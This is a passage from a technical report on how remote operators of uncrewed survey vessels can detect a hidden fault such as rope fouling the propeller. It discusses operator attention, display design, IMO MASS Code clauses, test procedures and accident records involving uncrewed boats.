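In the Trondheim experiment, participants supervised the ferry for either 5 or 30 minutes before the second boat became a danger. Cheng and colleagues found that the length of the wait had no significant effect on how quickly people took over. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) describe what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of participants and the same conditions. They found that the length of the wait affected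 boredom but had only minor effects on performance.

But half an hour in a laboratory is an easy test of attention, because participants expect the researchers to have planned something. Each participant also completed two interventions. The software detected the first problem and handed over control, but participants had to notice the second problem themselves. The first intervention had just given them a reason to stay alert that an operator six hours into a quiet survey would not have.

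Supervising several vessels had a stronger effect. In the model, the chance of failing to take over in time was about 6 per cent with one ferry and 31 per cent with three. The three-ferry trials also had more traffic, with 15 other boats instead of fewer than ten, so the number of ferries may not explain the whole difference. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis from Leiden, notes that there is little experimental work on how many vessels one person can monitor. Its study divided 13 participants into groups monitoring one, three or six vessels, and groups that small can reveal only large differences.

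Scheduled checks add to the operator's load. If the survey boat's propeller check starts 45 minutes after the last one ends and takes 15 minutes, it occupies a quarter of the operator's time. Three boats with staggered checks would occupy three-quarters. If the motor on one of them stalled, there would be about an even chance that the operator was busy checking another. A fourth boat would leave no free time. IMO recognises the general problem in the MASS Code, which gives adding a second ship to a remote operations centre as an example of a change that may require a review of the original approval.

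False calls take up time and can affect how the operator responds to the next call. In the earlier torque alarm example, about six in seven alarms were false. If that led an operator to ignore half of all alarms, an alarm that detects 80 per cent of ropes would produce a response to only 40 per cent. The company would then have to count the operator's reaction as part of the alarm's performance.

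One remedy is to show the operator how long an odd reading has lasted. *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, by Bogg and Birrell, describes a display for remote supervisors of automated road vehicles. It times how long a vehicle has been stationary and shows a visual alert 10 seconds after the vehicle stops. As the title indicates, the alert reduced unnecessary interventions. A similar timer could help on the survey boat, because a gust slows the boat for seconds, while a rope slows it until someone removes the rope. The timer wouldn't help the operator tell a rope from a steady headwind.

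The IMO wants watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, and a scheduled check gives the operator something to do. But if ropes foul the propeller once in 500 hours, an operator who checks every hour will find it clear about 499 times out of 500, so ticking a box marked "clear" could easily become a habit. Making the operator enter the boat's speed on each course would at least require them to read the numbers and give a supervisor a record to examine afterwards.

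### The same readings on another screen

In the Trondheim simulator, participants could see the boat that the ferry had failed to avoid. They could also handle two boats at once, which the software could not. When rope is caught on the propeller, neither the software nor the operator can detect it, so operators would probably succeed less often with hidden faults than they did in the experiment.

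Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones note in *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* that remote operators rely solely on data, technology and connectivity, and that there may be no crew aboard to witness an incident. They are discussing cyberattacks, but the same limits apply to a fouled propeller. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch expects decisions to become harder because operators lack the physical cues they would have aboard.

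Suppose the software calls the operator because the survey boat is half a knot slower than expected. The operator gets the same ambiguous GPS speed and motor current readings that the software used. Experience can only help the operator judge which cause is more likely or decide what else to find out.

Taking direct control at this point could make matters worse. Adding power, the obvious response to a slow boat, may wind the rope tighter. Changing speed and course by hand also disturbs the steady conditions the operator needs to compare the boat's performance with normal. It is better for the operator to take over the decision first, while the autopilot continues to hold the course and shaft speed. The operator can then stop the motor or order a test without steering.

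Transferring control can also cause confusion. Palbar Misas and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS John S McCain, whose crew mishandled the controls during a transfer and believed they had lost steering. The ship veered off course in the Singapore Strait and collided with the tanker Alnic MC, killing members of the warship's crew. A remote operator who takes the helm of a sluggish boat cannot look outside as that crew could, and has to consider whether the problem is the propeller, the radio link or the transfer itself. The display should therefore show who has control and confirm that the boat has obeyed the operator's first command.

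The view from the boat can also mislead the operator. In a collision on the River Humber in 2015, a pilot misjudged which way his ship was moving, partly because of the design of the bridge windows and the view through them. Palbar Misas and colleagues warn that remote navigators could become similarly disoriented. If the camera doesn't point straight ahead, an operator taking over needs a clear mark on the picture showing where the bow is.

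### What a person can add

The operator can narrow the gap only with information from outside the shared readings. The table lists ways to get it when a rope is suspected, along with the one remedy that must be done by hand.

| Action | What it adds | Who has to be at the vessel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use context | News of lost fishing gear on the route | Nobody | Changes the odds but doesn't show the propeller |
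| Compare with past behaviour | The boat's speed on the same line in a similar wind and tide | Nobody | Conditions never match exactly |
| Order a test manoeuvre | The boat's speed on opposite courses | Nobody | Can't separate rope from growth on the hull |
| Call a nearby ship | A view of any line trailing astern | A crew within sight | They can't see below the surface |
| Send an underwater camera | A picture of the propeller | A boat crew, unless the camera is already fitted | Needs clear water and takes time to arrive |
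| Cut the rope | A working propeller, if it has no other damage | Trained people alongside | Weather, delay and danger from the blades |

Context can change the decision even when the sensor readings stay the same. Suppose the torque alarm is silent and the software estimates the probability of rope at 0.2 per cent, well under the 1 per cent threshold for a call in the earlier example. The operator then hears on the radio that a trawler has lost a net nearby. If this news multiplies the odds of rope by ten, the probability rises to about 2 per cent and a check becomes worthwhile. The software could have made the same adjustment if someone had entered the report, so the company should give operators a simple way to enter such reports.

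An operator who has run the same boat all season may sense that it is usually quicker on a particular line, but software that keeps records can compare the boat with its past performance more consistently. The operator's advantage is remembering things nobody recorded, such as a heavier battery fitted that morning.

A nearby crew can see what the remote operator no longer can. The operator should ask a specific question, such as whether a line is trailing from the stern, because "Does the boat look all right?" tends to get a reassuring answer. If the crew sees a rope, the operator can stop the motor at once. If they see nothing, a rope may still be under water, so the operator shouldn't reset the timer for the next check based on their report.

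A remote operator can't cut a rope away from the propeller, and neither reversing the motor nor fitting a cutter to the shaft reliably removes it. If those fail, somebody has to go to the boat. The operator's most useful action may be to send the recovery boat before the diagnosis is certain, because the one in the contingency plan could take almost four hours to arrive, and the operator can cancel it as soon as a test shows that the propeller is working.

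Control then has to pass a second time, from the operator to the recovery crew alongside. If the operator or the software restarts the motor while somebody is reaching for the rope, the blades could seriously injure them. A safe procedure would have the crew switch off the motor's power at the boat and keep it off until they are clear. IMO's MASS Code calls for clear lines of authority between remote operators and crew aboard, and a company could apply the same principle to a recovery crew.

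### Showing what nobody is monitoring

An operator who sees a green light for propulsion has little reason to order a test or call a nearby ship. The light may accurately show that the motor controller has found no electrical fault, but the operator may take it to mean that the propeller is clear. The display needs to distinguish a good reading from the absence of any reading. The states proposed below, based on the earlier grades of coverage, would do this for the survey boat.

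| Label on the display | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A sensor measures the condition, and the reading is recent and within limits | Motor temperature |
| Estimated | Software infers the condition from other readings | Speed through the water |
| Last confirmed | A check answered the question at the time shown | Propeller clear, 38 minutes ago |
| Not monitored | No sensor or recent check covers the condition | Pot buoys ahead after dark |
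| No data | A sensor or link that should supply the answer has failed | Forward camera, no picture for 20 seconds |

The age of the information matters as much as its colour. After 45 minutes, "Propeller clear" should change to "Not monitored", even if no other reading has changed. A frozen camera picture needs a similar label, since an old image of open water looks like a new one.

A boat has so many unmonitored conditions that the operator would soon stop noticing a complete list. The display could show only those that matter in the current phase of the voyage and keep the rest on another page. For example, it would list pot buoys at dusk inside the fishing ground and remove them once the boat had left. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of display with remote vessel operators, so its effect on their decisions is unknown.

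Research on "automation transparency" looks at how to show people what automated software has detected, what it plans to do and why. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance (2023)* treats adequate contextual information as essential for human oversight of collision avoidance software. The Trondheim experiment by Veitch and colleagues gives this idea some support, since people performed worse without a decision support system. However, the experiment tested help with a visible danger and didn't measure the value of an explanation separately.

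When a fault is hidden from the sensors, an accurate explanation of the software's actions can still mislead the operator. The survey boat's software might report that it has ordered more thrust because the boat is below four knots. The operator would find this sensible and let the software continue. A better message would also state the assumption that no sensor supports, so that the operator can question it: "More thrust ordered to regain four knots. Assumes a clear propeller, last confirmed 38 minutes ago." The designer can find such assumptions in the list of information gaps, but the software can't identify them while it is running.

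### The MASS Code and a fault nobody can see

In clause 8.7.4, IMO says that operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation, assume responsibility and exercise control. It gives no figure for ample time, which is reasonable because a canal ferry and an ocean-going ship face very different deadlines. But it doesn't specify when the time begins, so a designer who counts from the alert could claim that five minutes is ample even if a rope has been on the propeller for an hour. Counting from the start of the fault is the safer interpretation, and it effectively limits the interval between checks.

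"Sufficient information" also has a strict and a lenient reading. On the strict reading, the operator must be able to find out whether the propeller is clear, so the company must provide a test, a camera or someone to look. On the lenient reading, the operator needs only enough information to exercise control safely. Stopping the motor and anchoring don't require a diagnosis, so a company could argue that it's enough to know the boat is slow and have a depth reading, though that argument is valid only where the anchor would hold.

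Clause 8.7.2 is more demanding because the IMO wants operators to be able and prepared at all times to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nobody could guarantee that when rope is caught in a boat's only propeller, so the clause makes more sense as a reason to restrict the route than as a promise about the operator's skill.

Clause 13.4 covers alerts for autonomous and remote functions. Its examples include a ship entering a fallback state or failing to reach one, an equipment failure, and a critical system leaving its operational design domain. All of these alerts require something to detect the condition first, and none is for a condition that no sensor covers. But IMO presents them only as examples, so a company can add an alert based on time or the boat's position.

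Under the general principles in clause 13.3, an alert should help the operator understand the consequences and choose an action. "Propeller check due" does neither, so a better alert would be "Propeller unconfirmed for 45 minutes; next line passes upwind of the reef; compare speeds before starting it". IMO also asks for no more than one alert per situation where practicable. If the boat is slow, late and drawing extra current, the software should present these signs together, because an operator who gets three separate alarms could miss that one rope would explain them all.

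Clause 14.2.2 is the most relevant to the rope. In it, IMO says that remote operators should not have any task that they can't carry out safely and effectively from the remote operations centre. The operator can order the speed comparison from ashore, but can't remove rope, or inspect the propeller if the boat has no underwater camera. The company must give those tasks to people who can reach the boat, or keep it where nobody will need to do them urgently.

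A company could avoid this result by never writing the task down, because Clause 14.2.2 restricts only the tasks that a company assigns. Crews used to notice a fouled propeller without being assigned to look for one. IMO links safe manning to a task allocation summary, which records how a ship's tasks are divided between people and software. The planner should copy every row of the gap list into that summary with a name beside each, including the rows that no remote operator can fill.

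## Testing the plan and learning from operations

The plan names who should act on each gap, but the company still has to test whether that person would discover a rope that leaves every reading normal. An endurance trial can't show this, because it tests whether the engine wears out, and rope comes from outside the engine. NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for its ships, oversaw a 720-hour engine test with no maintenance or human intervention, which made that engine model eligible for uncrewed vessels. The test was a good check for wear, but it didn't show how a boat would cope with rope.

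A test of the plan has to create the fault and withhold the information. The four tests in the table are suggestions, not a published procedure.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rope with normal readings | Whether timers and position triggers start a check, and how long a rope can stay hidden | Whether a real rope would affect the check as the programmer assumed |
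| Trial without warning the operator | Whether people carry out the checks properly on a dull day | How often ropes catch on the propeller |
| Drag load at sea | Whether the speed check works in real wind and tide | Whether a torque or vibration alarm would detect rope |
| Cut data link | Whether the boat starts its fallback alone, and whether the display ashore shows the loss | Whether anyone would find a rope while the link works |

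### Hiding the fault

In the simulation, an engineer adds rope to the propeller at a random moment but leaves the speed, motor current and temperature on the display unchanged. The engineer can do this easily by replaying a recording of an uneventful survey. The rope has an effect only when the operator runs a check, which then shows that the boat is slow on both courses.

Even this simple test can expose an error in the plan. The contingency plan allows for a rope to stay hidden for at most an hour, with up to 45 minutes until the next check and 15 to carry it out. But a rope that catches during a check may do so too late to affect the result, and would then stay hidden until the end of the next check, up to 75 minutes after it caught. To allow for the extra 15 minutes at a drift speed of one knot, the survey lines would have to be up to a quarter of a nautical mile further from the shore.

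In a blind trial, the operator knows that the company runs tests during the season but not when. That makes the trial a harder test of attention than the Trondheim experiment. Some trials should contain no fault, so that an operator who suspects a test can't score well by always reporting rope. If the trial uses the real boat, a second person has to know about it, watch for real hazards and be able to end the trial at once.

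A few successful trials don't show that a plan is reliable. Even if operators find the rope in all 20 trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 successes in a row. A small company is unlikely to manage that in one season, but it could combine results from several boats that use the same plan.

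### Adding drag and cutting the link

A real rope might wreck the motor, so the company can instead tow a drogue, a small underwater parachute that adds drag. For the boat in the half-knot example, a drogue roughly 15 centimetres across would pull with about 55 newtons and cut the speed through the water from 5 to 4.5 knots, assuming the hull's resistance rises with the square of its speed. The line should be short and well clear of the propeller, or it may get tangled in the blades.

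A drogue slows the boat as rope does, but the propeller still works normally. Its torque would rise to 7.7 newton metres, as in a headwind, rather than the 8.6 assumed for rope. A good torque alarm should therefore stay silent, and a company that didn't know this might replace an alarm that was working. The drogue is a fairer test of the speed comparison on opposite courses, because that comparison can't distinguish a fouled propeller from extra drag. To test a torque or vibration alarm, the company needs real rope and a propeller it is willing to damage, preferably in a tank.

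For the link test, someone switches off the boat's radio without telling the operator. The display should change to "No data", and the boat should wait for the time set in the plan and then start its stored fallback. Repeating the test with the link cut in only one direction is worthwhile, because a boat that can receive but not reply may carry out commands that the operator thinks have failed. A harder version adds the drogue to test whether the boat detects its poor progress and anchors.

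The test should cover the whole chain of calls, down to the recovery crew's phone. IIMS's *Dangers of lone watchkeeping and fatigue highlighted after loss of prawn trawler* (2026) describes the grounding and loss of the British trawler Crystal Stream in June 2025. Investigators found that its wheelhouse watch alarm wasn't connected to the autopilot and wasn't operating. Testing only the alarm's sounder might not have revealed the missing connection.

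### What to measure

The main measurement is time to discovery, which runs from the start of the fault until someone knows about it. Faults that nobody finds need a separate count because they have no discovery time and drop out of the average. Suppose two operators each face ten cases of rope caught on the propeller. One finds all ten, in an average of 40 minutes. The other misses four but has a better average, 15 minutes, because it covers only the six found.

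A call to the operator is unnecessary if an alarm or odd reading prompted it and nothing was wrong. A scheduled check that finds a clear propeller doesn't count as an unnecessary call, because the plan relies on those checks. The company should report unnecessary calls alongside missed faults, because adjusting an alarm threshold to reduce one increases the other.

A fallback fails if it doesn't leave the boat in the planned condition, for example if the anchor drops but drags. Even after ten successful anchorings in a row, the failure rate could still be 26 per cent. The boat also has to stay safe until someone arrives. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Propulsion of Fishing Vessel Carol Jean and Subsequent Sinking* describes a crewed vessel whose propeller caught a towline in March 2023 while those aboard were trying to reconnect a tow. The Coast Guard rescued them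 the next day. Four days after the rescue, the empty vessel flooded and sank at anchor. A survey company that relies on anchoring should therefore add flooding at anchor to its gap list.

### Entanglement and lost propulsion in the records

No accident investigator appears to have published a case of an uncrewed vessel fouling its own propeller. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because a company that clears a rope and carries on has little reason to report it. The closest records involve crewed ships, collisions and naval tests.

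*Rumpon and Rope* (Sharma, 2026) describes a crewed ship drifting off Indonesia while it awaited orders. People on the bridge saw a large foam fishing float pass along the ship's side and disappear near the stern. Someone looking from the steering gear compartment could see the rope at the propeller. Propulsion readings cannot reveal a rope while a ship drifts, so finding it depended on people aboard.

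Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that a 45-foot recreational boat hit an uncrewed 15.7-foot NOAA research vessel on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024, and the research vessel became jammed in the boat's starboard propeller pod. The research vessel was holding position automatically, returning to preset waypoints whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius. It could measure its own position but couldn't assess nearby traffic. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, its navigational cameras were off, and its remote pilot was working from home.

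The recreational boat's operator learned of the other vessel when the impact threw him to the deck. He stopped the engines and called for a tow. Two days after the collision, people at a harbour found an unknown craft lodged beneath the boat. WTOL's *NOAA claims ownership of watercraft found in Monroe County harbor* reports that NOAA then identified the craft as its own.

The NTSB concluded that passive monitoring had left the research vessel without a proper lookout. Switching on the cameras might still not have been enough. At 20 knots, the recreational boat covered a nautical mile every three minutes, about as long as the captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues said they needed in an emergency. The research vessel had no horn, and Swanson (2026) notes in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* that the boat's operator wasn't monitoring his radio.

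The accident also suggests that an uncrewed vessel usually can't detect whether other people have seen it, a gap that is easy to leave off a list. The NTSB wants NOAA to test whether boaters likely to meet its uncrewed vessels can detect them. A survey company could do this cheaply by asking local skippers to approach its boat and record how far away they are when they first notice it.

Sun glare, like a low hull, can make a vessel hard to see. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes a crewed boat that was heading into reflected sunlight near a wind farm when it hit an uncrewed vessel, which sank immediately. CHIRP questions whether the crew were watching radar and AIS as well as looking out. Riviera's *UK Government starts investigating CTV, autonomous vessel collision* covers an official investigation into a September 2025 collision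 between the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend and the uncrewed X-18 at the Greater Gabbard wind farm. CHIRP doesn't name the vessels, so the two reports may describe the same collision.

A loss of propulsion can lead to a collision even when people notice it at once. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters report, describes a test off California in which an autonomous boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another autonomous boat hit the stalled boat and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, an autonomous vessel under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error. The capsize is a good reason for a recovery crew to cut power to the motor before towing a boat, even if nobody needs to touch the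 propeller.

### The Navy's 13 shutdowns

The US Navy has counts from a much longer trial, Integrated Battle Problem 23.2, which ran from August 2023 to January 2024. Four prototype vessels travelled a combined 46,651 nautical miles, according to a Navy release (DVIDS, *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes*). Crews aboard supervised the software. The programme manager, Captain Scot Searles, said that vessel masters "disabled" the prototypes 13 times, or once every eight days, apparently meaning that they switched off the autonomy (Valenti, 2024, *Stormy seas*). He added that fewer than half of the 13 were described as actual concerns.

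The original source is a briefing that NAVSEA (2024) scheduled for 8 April 2024. The Navy doesn't appear to have published the slides, so the figure of 13 comes from journalists' reports. Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy* attributes it to the Overlord vessels, a group that includes Mariner and Ranger, so the count may not cover all four prototypes.

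Searles also reported 157 human interventions of all kinds, or one every 28 hours. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing ‘inappropriate’ interactions at sea*, 109 involved communications and command equipment or human convenience, which left 48 "of concern". The 28-hour and eight-day rates can't be based on the same length of time, because 157 intervals of 28 hours make about 183 days, while 13 intervals of eight days make 104.

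The published breakdowns of the 48 interventions also differ. DefenseScoop lists 17 for sensing and perception and another nine for manoeuvring decisions, whereas Valenti counts the nine among the 17. DefenseScoop's version fits the Navy's rates better. Searles put perception and autonomy interventions at one every four days, and at that rate DefenseScoop's total of 26 also works out to 104 days.

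All these numbers measure how often someone aboard noticed something and decided to act. A rope that nobody noticed would not be counted. The count would also fall if the masters paid less attention, so a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a safer vessel. Searles suggested that human captains can be overcautious. Valenti disagreed, and argued that false contacts in bad weather should be treated as an autonomy problem. Valenti reports in *SAS 2024* that leaving those contacts out lengthens the interval between interventions from four days to 12. A company whose boat will work in rough water should use the four-day figure.

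Some of the 109 interventions that the Navy set aside would be serious on a boat with nobody aboard. Someone on the vessel had to troubleshoot communications faults, and a remote operator might have lost contact. People aboard also filled gaps in sensor coverage. In one case, a master tracked another vessel into a blind spot caused by a blocked antenna, then judged that the software reacted too slowly when the vessel came out.

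Another 11 interventions concerned the hull, machinery or electrical systems. The published accounts don't break these down, so it isn't clear whether any involved a propeller. After the exercise, the Navy still had to work out how software would monitor a vessel's machinery the way an engineer on watch does.

### A known risk and an extended mission

Better sensing wouldn't have prevented the accident in CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes*, because the marine team already knew that the weather was getting worse. The team raised concerns, but management extended the mission under commercial pressure. This took the vessel beyond its planned limits, and it capsized on the way back to port. According to CHIRP, the operations team understood the danger but the commercial team didn't.

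A fixed turn-back time might have helped. If forecasters expect a gale at 18:00, the passage home takes three hours and the company wants an hour to spare, the boat has to leave by 14:00. A manager who asks at 13:00 for two more hours of surveying is then asking to break a limit everyone accepted that morning.

The limit works only if the operator can refuse to extend it. CHIRP wants companies to identify who has ultimate authority over deployment and recovery, and to let operational teams act without interference. A company could test whether operators can refuse by running a blind trial in which a manager phones the operator and asks for an extension. An operator who gives in may need more authority, which more training won't provide.

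### Revising the gap list

After each incident or near miss, the company should compare what people needed to know with what they were expected to know according to the list. In CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts*, an uncrewed vessel and its support boat left a fuelling jetty and were surrounded by sailing boats entering the harbour, and neither had room to manoeuvre safely. The table shows how this and other cases would lead to different revisions.

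| Finding | Example | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The list had no row for the problem | Yachts fill the harbour as the boat leaves | Add harbour traffic, with a call to the port before departure as the check |
| The grade was too high | The cameras are off while the boat holds position | Grade the row separately for that mode |
| The trigger came too late | A rope catches during a check and stays hidden for over an hour | Shorten the interval or move the route further out |
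| Someone overrode the plan | A manager extends the mission in worsening weather | Change who can approve an extension |

A change in how people use a vessel can create a gap in what its sensors detect, even if no equipment fails. The Australian research ship Nuyina grounded briefly off Heard Island in October 2025 after a decision to switch off its navigational echo sounders, which could interfere with scientific instruments. The Maritime Executive's *Switched Off Navigation Sounders a Factor in Nuyina Grounding, Says ATSB* (2026) treats that decision as a key factor. But the preliminary report behind ATSB's *Grounding of RSV Nuyina, off Heard Island* (2026) contains no analysis or findings, so the cause isn't settled.

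Software updates need the same review. Suppose an update makes the survey boat's autopilot hold a fixed boat speed instead of a fixed shaft speed. The autopilot then compensates for the rope, so the half-knot loss that was supposed to trigger a call no longer occurs. The engineer who wrote the update may never have seen the contingency plan, so the company should require a check of the gap list before it installs any update.

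Operating records can also improve the estimated fouling rate. If the company counts its original guess as 500 hours of experience with one rope found, and finds two more ropes in the next 300 hours, the new estimate is three in 800 hours, or one in about 267. Under the earlier cost formula, the interval between checks in open water falls from about 7 hours to about 5. The count should include ropes that crews discover when they lift the boat out of the water, because omitting them would make fouling seem rarer than it is.

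One person should be responsible for the list, probably the master ashore. CHIRP notes that a master may command several uncrewed vessels, so the master is more likely than a remote operator to notice the same problem on different boats. A designer would know the equipment better but might not hear about a near miss. The master will still need designers to report changes and operators to report odd readings, including those that turned out to be harmless.

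The master may also face the commercial pressure that CHIRP describes. A manager who wants to delete a row or relax a limit should therefore need the master's written agreement, with the reason and date. Every row should also show the date of its last review, so an auditor can find rows that nobody has checked since the boat or its work changed.
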